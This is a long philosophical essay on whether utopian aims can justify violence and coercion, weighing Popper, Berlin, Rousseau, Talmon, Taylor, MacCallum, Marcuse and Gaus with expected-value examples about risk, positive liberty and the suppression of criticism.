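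Popper rejected the idea that people alive today may serve as a means to a later stage of history because their own stage is passing. He replied that every generation is passing, so the same principle would require sacrificing each future period for the one after it. This is a good reply to someone who believes in endless progress, but a planner who believes in a final society can answer that the sacrifices will stop once it arrives.

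Popper also held that nobody should balance one person's misery against another person's happiness. This rules out killing 100 million people to make a trillion others happy, but it does not clearly rule out killing them to spare a trillion others from misery. Revolutionaries often promise such relief from misery, and Trotsky's stated aim was to end oppression. Popper thought that politics should concentrate on removing misery, so against Trotsky he has to rely on his stronger claim that one generation may not be used as a mere means to benefit another.

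An absolute right holds in every emergency. If nobody may ever kill an innocent person, a government may not do so even to save a million others. Many people find this too strict and would allow exceptions when enough lives are at stake.

Suppose that killing an innocent person is permissible only if it is expected to save at least 1,000 others. The planner may then act only if p × V exceeds 1,000 × C, and with the same figures the break-even chance rises from 0.0001 to 0.1. This rules out the plan with one chance in 1,000, but it permits a planner to go ahead if he is certain of success, or if he thinks the chance is one in five. Such a right makes confidence matter again, so it gives the least protection against the people Berlin was most worried about. A large enough V also overrides it. If V were ten times larger, a chance of just over 0.01 would be enough.

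### A ceiling on value

Alternatively, value might level off as more people benefit. Suppose saving a trillion lives counts for only ten times as much as saving 100 million. The final society would then need at least a 10% chance of coming about to justify killing 100 million people.

The problem with this view is easiest to see when nobody has to be killed. Imagine that a government can either save ten billion people for certain or take a 99.9 percent chance of saving a trillion. If saving ten billion already has nearly the maximum possible value, saving the other 990 billion adds almost none, and the government should choose the certain option, which seems far too cautious.

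In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas call a theory "timid" if it allows someone to pass up an arbitrarily large gain to avoid a tiny increase in risk. They call it "reckless" if it says someone should give up a certain good, however great, for an arbitrarily tiny chance of an enormous one. Francis's *Summary* of their paper gives everyday examples. It would be timid to run out of toilet paper because a car might hit you on the way to the shops, and reckless to borrow £20,000 from a loan shark for a party because you have a lottery ticket.

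Beckstead and Thomas show that anyone who avoids both timidity and recklessness must give up transitivity, the principle that if A is better than B, and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Suppose a planner has a reform that is certain to work. Someone offers a plan worth ten times as much, with 99.9 percent of the reform's chance of success. The planner accepts, and then receives another offer on the same terms. Each trade looks sensible, but after 10,000 of them the chance of success is only about one in 22,000. A planner who thinks the final plan is better than the original reform is reckless. One who refuses a trade along the way is timid at that point. One who thinks every trade was an improvement, but that the final plan is worse than the reform, has given up transitivity.

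Ignoring very small probabilities to avoid recklessness will not protect the planner's victims if the cut-off is low enough to count a chance of one in 1,000. A chance of that size is too large to ignore, since many people would refuse an operation that had one chance in 1,000 of killing them.

Eric Schwitzgebel draws a different lesson in *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool* (2024). He thinks decision theory is a tool that fails when values are huge, and that people can sometimes choose to violate it without being irrational. This seems right about the person who refuses to kill 100 million people for a one-in-1,000 chance, since that person doesn't need a complete theory of risk to refuse. But Schwitzgebel's view leaves people to judge when to stop calculating, and a planner with bad judgment may not stop.

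### Doubt about distant effects

A planner may also have no good reason to think the distant future will turn out as intended. In a passage Berlin quoted in The New York Review of Books, Herzen compares progress to Moloch, a god who demands human sacrifice. Moloch backs away as the workers approach, and can promise them only that everything will be beautiful after they are dead. Herzen calls an infinitely distant goal "a trap" and says people need something closer to work for, even if it is only their wages or some enjoyment of the work.

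If the goal keeps receding forever, p is zero and no value of V can justify the cost. If the goal is only distant, p is lower but still above zero, so a large enough V still can. For example, a project with a 20 percent chance of collapsing for good in each decade would have about an 11 percent chance of surviving a century, and that chance would take more than four centuries to fall below the break-even point of 0.0001.

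Herzen's demand for wages does not depend on probabilities. He compares the living to galley slaves hauling a barge for people they will never meet, and the slaves would have a complaint even if the barge were sure to arrive. He therefore sides with Popper against premise 5, though not consistently. The essay on him in The New York Review of Books describes moods in which he wanted a great revolutionary storm, even if it destroyed everything he valued. The Moloch passage comes from *From the Other Shore*, and Togawa's study of that book, *ゲルツェンの『向う岸から』について*, also warns against identifying the speakers in the book's dialogues with Herzen.

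Berlin's own doubts were about prediction. He wrote that nobody can legislate for "the unknown consequences of consequences of consequences", and that revolutions and wars seldom have the effects people expect. In his view, the deaths are certain, but the ideal remains unrealized and the habit of killing grows.

This objection is stronger than it first looks, because a plan that might produce an enormous good might also produce an enormous evil. Suppose that force has one chance in 1,000 of creating the final society and two chances in 1,000 of creating a lasting tyranny that is as bad as the final society is good. If V is a trillion lives, the plan has an expected loss of a billion lives, before counting the 100 million people it kills. Raising V makes the expected loss larger. To justify the plan, the planner has to show that the great good is more likely than the great evil, which seems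 doubtful under a government willing to kill 100 million people.

But doubt about distant effects applies to peaceful policies too, and some of those are still justified. For example, people have reason to store nuclear waste so that it will not leak in 1,000 years, because they know how radioactive material behaves and that it will still be harmful. They know much less about how a society will develop after a revolution. The objection therefore depends on how reliable each prediction about future people is, not on giving those people less weight, and a planner could in principle meet it with better evidence.

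### Jones's principle against utopian violence

Jones turns this kind of doubt into a general rule, which he calls the "principle against utopian violence". Because deep uncertainty about the future makes it impossible to identify the ideal society with confidence, nobody can justify violence as a way to help bring that society about. The principle still allows violence for more certain and attainable ends, such as ending slavery or stopping an aggressor who is killing civilians.

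Jones's evidence is the history of apocalyptic movements. At worst, they led to useless slaughter, as when thousands of German peasants died following the preacher Thomas Müntzer. Jones's best case is the American Civil War, in which apocalyptic beliefs inspired some of the Union soldiers who freed slaves. Those soldiers ended a great injustice but left behind a deeply flawed society, and no violent movement has yet produced an ideal one.

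He also concedes that one could make a strong case for violence if there were compelling evidence that it would bring about utopia. His principle is therefore a judgment about the evidence people have, not a right that holds whatever the evidence shows. Someone who accepts it has no objection in principle to a planner with good enough evidence.

The historical record is also weaker evidence than Jones needs against a planner who multiplies probabilities by values. A rule that goes back to the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace estimates the chance of success as the number of past successes plus one, divided by the number of attempts plus two. After 100 attempts and no successes, it gives 1 in 102, or about 0.01. This is still about 100 times the break-even chance in the example, and the estimate would fall to that level only after about 10,000 failures. Laplace's rule favors the planner because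 it starts by assuming that every possible success rate is equally likely. Even so, a record of failure cannot show that the chance is small enough when V is a trillion lives.

Jones considers a defender of utopian violence who argues that, since the future is uncertain, nobody can say that a particular project will fail. He replies that failing to show an ideal is mistaken does not give anyone plausible grounds to believe in it. His reply is strongest when combined with the possibility of a lasting tyranny. If the planner has no good evidence about where violence will lead, there is no more reason to expect the ideal society than tyranny, and the certain deaths count decisively against the plan.

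### Berlin on desperate situations

Berlin was close to Jones in accepting that desperate situations can justify coercion, including revolutions, wars and even assassinations. He thought that the first public duty was to avoid extreme suffering, and he suspected that utilitarian solutions do good more often than not. Yet although he accepted trade-offs in most of politics, he ruled out some acts altogether, including slavery, the gas chambers and torture for political gain.

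Violence is easier to defend when its goal is near, because people can check whether it is working. Soldiers who attack a prison camp know whom they are trying to free, and within days they know whether they have succeeded. If the attack fails, they can stop. A ruler who promises harmony in 100 years can keep killing for a lifetime without having to admit that the plan has failed.

But rulers can also exaggerate how desperate a situation is. Trotsky defended the hostage decree partly by saying that treacherous commanders threatened the revolution with immediate destruction. Preventing that was a near-term goal, so Berlin's preference for near-term goals does not by itself rule out the decree. Berlin also required that people who take drastic action never forget that they may be mistaken. Trotsky expressed no such doubt when he defended the decree almost twenty years later. His main regret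 was that the revolution had not been harsher from the beginning.

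## When force is described as what people really want

Premise 6 is that those who refuse the final society are mistaken or malicious, so their refusal carries no weight. But even a mistaken refusal usually carries some weight. If an adult in her right mind refuses a blood transfusion, her doctors may not force it on her, even if she is wrong about the risks. The planner therefore needs a reason to give a mistaken refusal no weight. Berlin thought that many rulers had found one in the idea of freedom.

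### Negative and positive liberty

In *Two Concepts of Liberty*, Berlin distinguished two senses of freedom. Negative liberty concerns how much people can do without interference from others. Positive liberty concerns who or what controls them, and comes from the wish to be one's own master. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Positive and Negative Liberty* compares negative liberty to the number of doors open to someone, and positive liberty to going through the right doors for the right reasons.

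A gambler who wants to stop but can't has negative liberty, because nobody makes him enter the casino or would prevent him from walking past it. But he isn't his own master, since a craving he would rather be rid of controls how he spends his evenings.

Berlin objected to what some supporters of positive liberty had turned it into, but he did not think the idea itself was a fraud. The Open University's *Two concepts of freedom* quotes a passage in which he declined to condemn the ideal of self-perfection and said that positive liberty was at the heart of the demands for self-direction behind "the most powerful and morally just public movements of our time".

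### From self-mastery to obedience

Suppose a government wants peasants to give up their land and join a collective farm, and one man refuses. An official could start from the ideal of self-mastery and reason as follows.

1. People are free when they are their own masters.
2. This man is not, because greed and ignorance rule him. He has a higher, rational self and a lower self made up of passing desires.
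3. His higher self is the voice of reason, or of the class or nation he belongs to.
4. The party knows what reason, or his class, requires, and it requires the collective farm.
5. He therefore really wants to join, whatever he says.
6. Making him join carries out his own will, and so frees him.

Berlin agreed that it was sometimes justified to coerce people for the sake of a goal, such as public health, that they would pursue themselves if they were more enlightened. He objected mainly to step 5. The official may believe that the peasant would choose the farm if he were wiser, but Berlin called it a "monstrous impersonation" to treat that hypothetical choice as one the peasant has actually made.

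Steps 3 and 4 depend on something like premise 1. Reason must give everyone compatible answers for the party to be able to work out what the peasant's reason requires without asking him. According to Berlin, the argument assumes that the ends of all rational beings fit into a single pattern, which some people see more clearly than others. If value pluralism is true, two rational peasants could know all the same facts and still rank independence and security differently.

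Premise 4 would give a different reason for taking the land. A planner who relies on it admits that the peasant loses some liberty but claims that the final society is worth more, whereas the official denies that the peasant loses any. Berlin thought people should admit such losses even when they are justified, because "a sacrifice is not an increase in what is being sacrificed".

Describing force as what people really want can make someone readier to use it. A planner who counts coercion as a harm has a reason to try persuasion first, but an official who thinks that force sets people free has less reason to wait. The description can also get around objections based on rights. Someone who rejects premise 5 and believes that nobody may take a man's land without his consent could still approve of taking it if they believed that the man's real self had consented.

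Killing the peasant is harder to describe as freeing him. To do so, the official needs the collective version of step 3, in which the peasant's true self is his class. Because the class survives him, the official can claim that it is freer without him.

### Rousseau and Talmon

The most famous phrase for this idea comes from Rousseau's *The Social Contract* (1762). Rousseau wanted a form of association that would protect all its members while each of them still obeyed only himself. His solution was for everyone to accept the direction of the general will, the will that people share as citizens. Each person also has a private will, which may lead him to want the rights of a citizen without the duties. Rousseau wrote that the whole community would compel such a person to obey, which "means nothing less than that he will be forced to be free".

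Talmon thought the general will became the driving force of what he called totalitarian democracy, a dictatorship based on ideology and popular enthusiasm. On his reading, the general will is like a theorem in that it is true whether or not anyone votes for it, and everyone would recognize it if ignorance and selfish interests did not cloud their judgment.

Talmon asked how people can be free if only one pattern of life is acceptable, and called this the paradox of freedom. Totalitarian democrats tried to solve it by thinking of people "as they were meant to be" instead of as they are. They could then coerce anyone who disagreed and still consider themselves democrats. They expected coercion to end when everyone had learned to live in harmony, but Talmon pointed out that it might instead end because they had eliminated all their opponents.

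Parts of Rousseau's text support this reading. He says the sovereign, meaning the citizens acting as one body, "is always what it should be" and need not give its subjects any guarantee. He also says that following mere appetite is slavery, while obeying a law we prescribe to ourselves is liberty. A reader who combines these passages could conclude that a citizen who resists the law is resisting his own will.

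But in the same sentence, Rousseau gives another reason for the compulsion, which is that it protects each citizen "against all personal dependence". The encyclopedia article *General Will* describes these words as less noticed. Suppose a landowner refuses to pay the tax that funds the courts. If everyone did the same, the courts would close, and weaker people would be at the mercy of stronger ones. Making the landowner pay also helps protect him from anyone stronger than he is. This is an ordinary argument for enforcing the law, and it doesn't require a hidden self.

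Other passages in Rousseau fit Talmon's reading badly. Rousseau begins by promising to take people as they are and laws as they might be, which is almost the reverse of Talmon's formula. He also holds that no fundamental law can bind the people as a body, not even the social contract itself. A government that followed him on this could not make a final society permanent, which premise 7 would allow it to do.

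Rousseau also warned that the people may deliberate badly even though the general will is always right. This warning should make an assembly less confident that it has found the general will, but it also lets a small group claim to know better than the assembly. The *Editors' Introduction* to a Cambridge volume quotes Bertrand Russell's 1945 complaint that the doctrine let a leader identify himself with his people without needing the ballot box.

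Kateb (1961), in *Aspects of Rousseau's Political Thought*, called the totalitarian reading of Rousseau a slander and held Talmon mainly responsible for it. The charge is fair if Talmon was describing what Rousseau wanted. But Talmon's claim that Rousseau "gave rise to totalitarian democracy" could be true of Rousseau's influence even if the result would have appalled him.

Irving Kristol raised a different objection in *Two Varieties of Democracy* (Commentary, 1952), his review of Talmon's book. He complained that Talmon took the ideology of these regimes for fact. He could not see how the Jacobin government was a dictatorship of the popular masses when Talmon had shown how the elections of 1793 were rigged. This is a good objection to the phrase "popular enthusiasm", but it doesn't show that the Jacobins were insincere, because people who sincerely believe they know what the public really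 wants also have little reason to count votes.

### The bridge, the school and the camp

Ordinary paternalists interfere with people for their own good and admit that they are interfering. Liberal governments do this too, and the political theorist Barbara Goodwin has accused liberals of overlooking their own coercion. An official who describes force as what people really want makes the stronger claim that no one has been coerced.

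It can be hard to tell whether force overrides a person's wishes or carries them out. In *On Liberty*, John Stuart Mill imagined a man about to cross an unsafe bridge when there is no time to warn him. Mill thought a passer-by could seize him without really infringing his liberty, because he does not want to fall into the river. So even Mill appealed to what a person really wants. But the man actually has this wish, and he can confirm it once someone explains the danger. If he says he knew about the bridge and wants to cross anyway, the passer-by can no longer claim to be carrying out his wishes.

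Compulsory schooling lasts much longer. An official who brings a truant ten-year-old back to class is coercing her, not obeying her hidden will, and he needs a good reason. He has one, because she is too young to weigh the choice, reading will help her in almost any life she chooses, and the compulsion ends at a known age.

The German philosopher J. G. Fichte, whom Berlin quotes, thought education must work so that "you will later recognize the reasons for what I am doing now". A pupil's later agreement is some evidence that the schooling was good for her, but not much, because the school helped form the judgment she now uses. It is better evidence if the school also taught her enough to criticize her schooling. Fichte applied the same reasoning to adults. He held that compulsion is also a kind of education, and that the people with the highest insight of their time may use it on everyone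 else.

Suppose the government sends the peasant to a camp for re-education. He already knows what a collective farm is, so the officials can't end the disagreement by telling him a simple fact, as the passer-by could at the bridge. There is no age at which he may leave, and they will release him only when he agrees. They treat his objections as proof that he is still irrational. If he thanks them after two years, that shows very little, because he had to agree to get out and the camp may have changed what he wants.

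The man at the bridge can show within a minute that the passer-by has misjudged him. The pupil may have to wait until she grows up, although her parents can object in the meantime. Nothing the peasant says in the camp could show that the officials are wrong.

### Taylor on better and worse desires

The Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor defended part of the idea of positive liberty in *What's wrong with negative liberty* (1985), an essay first published in 1979. He compared London with communist Albania. Londoners could worship as they liked but had to stop at many traffic lights, while Albanians had little religious freedom and few traffic lights. If freedom depended only on how many actions the rules restrict, Albania might count as freer. This seems absurd because religion matters much more to people than driving through a junction without stopping. So to compare how free people are,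 we have to judge which of their purposes matter more.

Taylor thought people also have to make such judgments about their own desires. The gambler's craving and his wish to quit don't count equally, and fear or self-deception can make someone unfree even when nobody interferes. People can also be wrong about which of their desires matter most. If Taylor is right, step 2 may be true of some people, and critics can't refute the official by denying that some desires are better than others. Taylor warned that critics of positive liberty usually attack its most extreme versions, such as the doctrine of official communism.

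But the official must also show that he knows better than the peasant and that this gives him the right to use force. The peasant may be mistaken about himself without the party knowing any better. A close friend might know better, but an official who has met him once and has a quota of farms to fill probably does not. Even if he does, he may have no right to use force, just as the doctors had no right to force the transfusion on their patient.

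Force wouldn't necessarily make the peasant freer, either. On Taylor's account, being free involves understanding and controlling oneself, and the police can't do that for anyone. Berlin attributed a similar view to Immanuel Kant, who thought that people become free by knowing why they ought to act in a certain way, which nobody else can do for them.

Force can sometimes help people control themselves. If a gambler puts his name on a casino's list of banned customers, the doorman who turns him away is enforcing a decision the gambler actually made. Anyone who acts on what people would want if they were better informed, as some propose AI should, has no such decision to rely on and has to guess.

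### MacCallum on one concept of liberty

Other critics doubt that there are two concepts of liberty. MacCallum (1967), in *Negative and Positive Freedom*, argued that freedom always involves a person, an obstacle the person is free from, and something the person is free to do or become. He thought that people who seem to disagree about freedom usually disagree about who the person is, what counts as an obstacle, or what the person should be free to do. He also thought it distorting to sort writers into two camps. Berlin counted John Locke as a champion of negative liberty, yet Locke wrote that a law hardly deserves to be called confinement if it only keeps us out of "bogs and precipices".

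MacCallum's scheme separates the peasant's claim from the official's.

| | Who is free? | From what? | To do what? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The peasant's claim | The man who lives on the farm | Police and officials | Keep his land |
| The official's claim | His rational self, or his class | Greed and ignorance | Live under socialism |

Collective farming could free peasants as a class from ignorance and still take away one peasant's freedom to keep his land. These claims are about different people and different obstacles, so both can be true. The official still has to explain why the peasant's loss doesn't matter.

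If MacCallum is right, Berlin's warning still holds, but it becomes a warning about the word "person". Berlin partly recognized this. He wrote that someone who manipulates the definition of man enough can make freedom mean anything, and he conceded that people could do the same with negative liberty, by saying that only the "real" man within must be left alone. He thought that positive liberty had been easier to manipulate this way in practice. He said the steps from self-mastery to despotism were "historically and psychologically intelligible" even if they were not logically valid. His claim is therefore closer to the causal reading than to the justifying one.

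MacCallum left room for some wider ideas of the person. He asked why colonized peoples might feel freer under local tyrants than under well-meaning foreign administrators. Berlin thought they mainly wanted status and recognition, which he considered close to freedom but distinct from it. MacCallum replied that Berlin had not looked carefully enough at the reasons for regarding rule by one's own people as self-rule. He has a point, since a colony that becomes independent gains control over its own affairs. But if its new president jails a journalist, the journalist has still lost her freedom, and the nation's independence does not mean she agreed to go to prison.

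## Why a fixed aim leads to the suppression of criticism

Popper thought that a government with a fixed aim would silence its critics, because it believes that it knows which society is best (premise 2) and that nothing learned later could be a reason to change the aim (premise 7). A government that is sure of its plan might instead give a peasant's objections no weight but still let him voice them, because it considers him a harmless crank.

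### From blueprint to censorship

Suppose a party takes power and draws up a sixty-year plan to turn an industrial country into a federation of self-sufficient farming villages. Agronomists can tell the party how many people each hectare will feed, but not whether village life is better than city life. Popper similarly argued that a scientist can't use physics to decide whether it is right to build a plough, an aeroplane or an atomic bomb.

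He thought people could argue about aims, and he offered his own case against blueprints as an attempt to do so. But he claimed that argument will not always produce agreement, even if the party is right. Its leaders might have an excellent philosophical case for village life, and some city dwellers would still reject it after hearing it. The party would then have to decide what to do about them.

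Now suppose a rival party wants a country of large industrial cities. Ordinary politicians might compromise. But building some cities would not bring the country closer to a life in villages, so people who think political action is rational only if it serves one settled end will see the compromise as irrational. Popper therefore compared disputes between blueprints to disputes between religions, and he doubted that rival utopians could tolerate each other. Catholics and Protestants do now live together peacefully in most of Europe, largely because governments stopped trying to make everyone join the same church. Rival utopians can't make peace in this way, because two plans for the whole of society can't both govern one country.

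The plan also takes a long time. The philosopher J. McKenzie Alexander notes in *We can work it out* (2024) that people first suggested the ideas behind London's Elizabeth line, a 42-kilometre railway, in 1919, and that the line opened in 2022. Rebuilding a society would take generations. Power would pass from one leader to the next, and any of them might prefer a different blueprint.

Meanwhile, people change their minds. Workers who were glad to leave the factories in the first year may miss them by the twentieth. If the party changes its aim to suit them, it may find that it has been moving away from the new aim all along, perhaps because it has demolished the power stations that the cities would need. Further changes could leave it going in circles. To avoid this, it has to keep the aim constant for sixty years, and Popper saw no way to do that except by violence, in his broad sense of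 the word. The party must suppress criticism, destroy the opposition and, as far as possible, stamp out "all memory" of competing aims, since a villager who remembers the cities knows that there is another way to live even if no dissident says so.

The weakest step is the claim that changing the aim would waste the sacrifices already made. If the party has deported the people of a province, nothing it does now will undo their suffering. A planner who cares only about outcomes should therefore ask only which aim is best from here on. Past sacrifices can't justify suppression, but they may help to cause it, because a minister who admits that the plan was wrong also admits that he deported those people for nothing. In *The Open Society and Its Enemies*, Popper warned that people become dogmatically attached to a blueprint after making countless sacrifices for it, and that powerful interests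 come to depend on its success.

Popper acknowledged that the utopian method could be rescued, but only if the ideal were absolute and unchanging and there were rational ways to establish, once and for all, what it is and how best to reach it. He thought that even Plato would have conceded that there is no such way to determine the ideal, and that at most a kind of intuition could reveal it. When two planners' intuitions conflict, neither planner has evidence to offer the other.

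Another of his arguments, directed at people who claim to predict history, also counts against premise 7. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarizes it, knowledge affects what happens in society, and nobody can predict future knowledge, because anyone who could would already have it. Similarly, the party would need some idea of what people will learn over sixty years to be sure that none of it could be a reason to change the plan.

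A lasting conviction can still be reasonable. Someone can be confident that no future discovery will justify slavery without knowing what the discoveries will be. But a plan that settles the size of villages, the crops they grow and the schooling of their children could turn out to be wrong in hundreds of ways, so premise 7 becomes less plausible as the plan becomes more detailed.

### How rulers lose sight of their mistakes

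Even a ruler who wanted to correct the plan would struggle to find out what was wrong with it. Popper argued that authoritarian government discourages criticism, so a benevolent dictator seldom hears complaints and can't tell whether his measures are doing any good. The problem is worse for a ruler rebuilding a whole society, because the work will inconvenience many people for years and he has to ignore many complaints to get anything done.

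Suppose people in several of the new villages report a food shortage. Officials know that some villagers are hiding grain and that others hate the plan and would lie to discredit it. If the officials punish everyone who reports a shortage, they will stop the true reports along with the false ones, and next year's reports will look better whether or not there is enough to eat.

Popper had worked out this argument by 1940, when he gave a lecture called "Ideal and reality in society". *Karl Popper on rewrites* (leontrolski, 2022) reprints the lecture for programmers who are tempted to discard working software and start again. Popper still thought of Soviet reforms as piecemeal at the time, so he had not simply tailored the argument to the Soviet Union. This makes Soviet planning a fair test of it.

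In Alexander's account, if the plan called for 1,000 coffins in an area and only 800 people died, funeral directors still had to make the other 200. Planners measured success by the amount of raw material used, so factories made sofas bigger and chandeliers so heavy that they might rip out of the ceiling. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev complained about the chandeliers in 1957, so some bad news evidently reached the top. But his remedy was to have the central planners set prices for goods, which left the planners as short of local knowledge as before.

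Alexander uses the Soviet case to repair another of Popper's arguments. Popper wrote that we cannot know how to redesign a whole society because we have too little experience of such planning. Alexander replies that people who lack experience can gain it. He still accepts Popper's conclusion, because people have repeatedly tried to gain that experience and failed. On this view, the case against premise 2 depends on a record of failure, and a planner can always hope to succeed where others failed.

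Planners may also blame the people instead of the plan. No designer can fully foresee how people will behave in a new institution, and according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Popper thought utopian planners would react by trying to mould men and women to fit the new society. They will then learn nothing even from the complaints that reach them, because they will treat each complaint as a fault in the person who made it.

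### What the ability to revise is worth

Suppose that permanently imposing the village plan is worth 100 if the plan is right and −100 if it is wrong. The party could instead let critics speak and remain able to change course. The debate and delay would subtract 5, but the party would learn whether the plan is right. If it is wrong, the country could switch to an alternative worth 60.

Let q be the probability that the plan is right. The expected values are:

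- Imposing the plan: 100q − 100(1 − q) = 200q − 100
- Staying open: 95q + 55(1 − q) = 40q + 55

| Confidence in the plan (q) | Impose it for good | Stay open |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 75 |
| 80% | 60 | 87 |
| 95% | 90 | 93 |
| 99% | 98 | 94.6 |
| 100% | 100 | 95 |

The two options are equally good when q is 155/160, or about 97%. Below that, the party should stay open, even if it is 95% confident in the plan. Openness leaves the party only 5 worse off if the plan is right, but it leaves the country 155 better off if the plan is wrong.

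Someone who accepts premises 2 and 7 in full is 100% certain, and so sees drawbacks but no benefits in staying open to criticism. This makes silencing critics look like just a way of avoiding waste.

The break-even point depends on the assumptions.

| Change to the example | Confidence at which imposing becomes better |
|---|---|
| No change | 97% |
| Debate reveals a mistake only half the time | 94% |
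| Debate leads people to drop a correct plan one time in ten | 95% |
| An emergency raises the cost of staying open to 50 | 69% |
| The stakes are 1,000 times larger, but openness still costs 5 | 99.997% |

A planner's best reply is to point to emergencies, because even moderate confidence can justify acting without further debate if delay would do enough harm. This gives rulers who dislike criticism a motive to declare emergencies.

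Higher stakes, unlike a fixed aim, give a planner more reason to allow criticism. A very valuable final society can seem to justify killing people for a small chance of reaching it, but it also makes a permanent mistake about the aim much worse. If openness does no more harm than it did when the stakes were lower, a planner who cares about the distant future has more reason than anyone else to listen to critics.

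The example also assumes that the party's confidence is accurate. Suppose planners who feel 99% sure are right only 90% of the time. They would calculate that they should impose their plans, for an expected value of 98. Imposing them would actually average 80, while staying open would average 91. They are especially likely to be overconfident if they have already silenced the people who could have told them they were wrong.

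No ruler has yet been able to impose a plan permanently, though advanced AI might make that possible. Even the most repressive governments of the past eventually fell or changed, so suppressing criticism has usually delayed revision of the plan rather than prevented it, though many people can die during the delay.

### Piecemeal engineering

Popper's rule for piecemeal reformers was to fight concrete evils instead of pursuing abstract goods. A reformer picks the most urgent evil, such as illiteracy, and attacks it directly by building schools, without first deciding what the best society would be. Popper thought people could fairly easily agree on which evils are worst, because they suffer from them now and can describe them to others, whereas they know ideal goods only from their own dreams and those of poets and prophets.

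In *The Open Society and Its Enemies*, Popper recommended changing one institution at a time. If a new unemployment insurance scheme fails, the damage is limited and the government can adjust the scheme. The government also has a good chance of finding out why the scheme failed, which would be much harder if it had changed the tax system, the schools and the courts in the same year. Popper hoped politicians might even start looking for their own mistakes instead of explaining them away.

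Popper considered the objection that small experiments are unrealistic because, for example, socialism in one isolated village tells us little about how it would work in a country. He agreed about the village but replied that a new tax or a new kind of insurance is also an experiment, and it takes place within ordinary society. He responded similarly to the point that engineers design whole factories at once. He said engineers can do so only because they and others have already learned from many small improvements to earlier machines and factories.

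Popper said that piecemeal reformers may hope for a perfect society one day, and even have a blueprint of it in mind, as long as they don't make everything else wait for it. He also admitted that people have achieved ideals that others had dogmatically called impossible. His example was civil peace, where institutions suppress crime within a country without tyranny.

Popper's line between concrete evils and abstract goods is less clear than he suggests. His list of evils that people can readily agree on includes "national oppression", yet nations have fought long wars over which of them was oppressing the other. People may agree that poverty is bad but disagree bitterly about whether to cure it with markets or state ownership. Popper is right that evils are easier to identify than ideals, but the remedies can be as controversial as any plan for an ideal society.

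Popper used Lenin's New Economic Policy to show that even revolutionaries have to fall back on piecemeal methods. After the sweeping changes of "war communism" had led to economic collapse, Lenin brought back money, markets and some private property. The example is also awkward for Popper, because it shows that a government with a fixed final aim can learn from failure and change its methods. But it supports his prediction that such a government will suppress its critics. The Communist Party congress that began the new policy in March 1921 also banned organized factions within the party, which made it harder for anyone to challenge the leadership.

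### Marcuse's reply

The German-American philosopher Herbert Marcuse, a Marxist critic of both capitalism and Soviet communism, thought Popper had misidentified the causes of violence. In *Notes on the Problem of Historical Laws*, Marcuse (1959) reviewed Popper's *The Poverty of Historicism* for *Partisan Review*. In that book, Popper blames much twentieth-century terror on a belief in laws of historical destiny and recommends piecemeal reform as the remedy.

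In the review, which a Chilean journal published in Spanish as *Notas respecto del problema de las leyes historicas*, Marcuse accepted that people have often used philosophies of history to justify killing, but he denied that such beliefs explain it. He thought fascist terror grew out of a policy of expansion that a democracy with a strong labor opposition would not have allowed. He argued that Stalin's terror came from forcing rapid industrialization on a backward and often hostile population so that the country could resist its enemies. Stalin's plan crushed theoretical discussion instead of putting a theory into practice.

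This objection applies to the causal reading, so it does not refute Popper's account of what a fixed aim requires. A government racing to build steel mills before the next war also has a single aim that no one may question. If Marcuse is right about Stalin, rapid industrialization can lead to the suppression of criticism just as a vision of the perfect society can, and Popper's argument covers more cases than he intended.

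Marcuse also said that liberals who favor gradual reform have failed to prevent violence and have readily answered it with violence of their own, in good conscience. Popper could accept the second charge, since he openly supported using force against aggressors. The first charge is more damaging. In his 1947 address, Popper offered reasonableness as the only alternative to violence, but he admitted that it takes two people to have a reasonable discussion. A piecemeal reformer has no special method for dealing with an opponent who refuses to take part.

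On one point, Marcuse makes Popper's fear more realistic. Popper had argued that total control of society is logically impossible, because each new control creates new relationships that would also need controlling. Marcuse replied that a government doesn't have to control every relationship if it holds the key positions and institutions. The village party could not supervise every conversation, but it could control a great deal through the newspapers, the courts and the police.

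### Getting stuck on a small hill

A different objection is that reformers who take only small steps may stop too soon. A climber in fog who always walks uphill may only reach the top of a foothill, and from there would have to go down first to reach the mountain.

The philosopher Gerald Gaus turned this picture into a model in *The Tyranny of the Ideal* (2016), and Gaus (2018) gives a small version. A society can use a market, a bureaucracy or a democratic vote to provide each of public goods, private goods, incomes and jobs, which makes 81 (3⁴) possible societies. Gaus scores four of them for justice as a democratic socialist might.

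| Society | Public goods | Private goods | Incomes | Jobs | Justice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local improvement | Bureaucracy | Market | Bureaucracy | Market | 60 |
| Present society | Bureaucracy | Market | Market | Market | 50 |
| Step towards the ideal | Vote | Market | Market | Market | 40 |
| Ideal | Vote | Market | Vote | Vote | 100 |

Voting on public goods brings the society closer to the ideal but makes it less just, because markets still set incomes and the rich can use their wealth to control the vote. Letting officials set incomes raises its justice score to 60, but Gaus suggests that this leads away from the ideal by giving power to experts instead of citizens. He calls this dilemma "The Choice". It is between "relatively certain (perhaps large) local improvements in justice", as quoted from his book in *Introduction to Symposium on Gerald Gaus’ The Tyranny of the Ideal*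 (2017), and a less certain ideal.

The problem arises because institutions affect one another. Gaus borrows a model from the biologist Stuart Kauffman, in which N is the number of parts in a system and K is the number of other parts that affect how well each part works. If K is 0, each reform has the same effect whatever else the society does, and a series of improvements will lead to the best society. As K rises, local peaks appear, where any one change makes things worse even though a much better society is possible. When K reaches its maximum, N − 1, knowing how good one society is doesn't help you predict how good another would be, even if they differ in only one respect.

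A strictly piecemeal reformer would move from 50 to 60 and might then get stuck. But Gaus doesn't conclude that people should head for the ideal. He asks how anyone can know that it scores 100 when it is so unlike any society they have lived in. He expects people to reassess the ideal drastically once they get partway there, so that it "changes before our eyes". The model is therefore a problem for premises 2 and 7 as well as for piecemeal reform. According to the Niskanen Center's review *Political idealism leads us astray*, Gaus thinks the economist Amartya Sen was more right than wrong to say that we can recognize improvements without knowing what perfect justice looks like.

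Someone can reasonably choose to pursue the ideal over a local improvement while being far from certain of reaching it. Suppose the ideal scores 100, the local improvement scores 60, and a society that sets out for the ideal but gets stuck scores 40. Ignoring the time spent on the way, setting out is better on average if the chance of success is more than one in three. The gamble is safer if the society can turn back, and it can do that only if people are free to report that things are getting worse.

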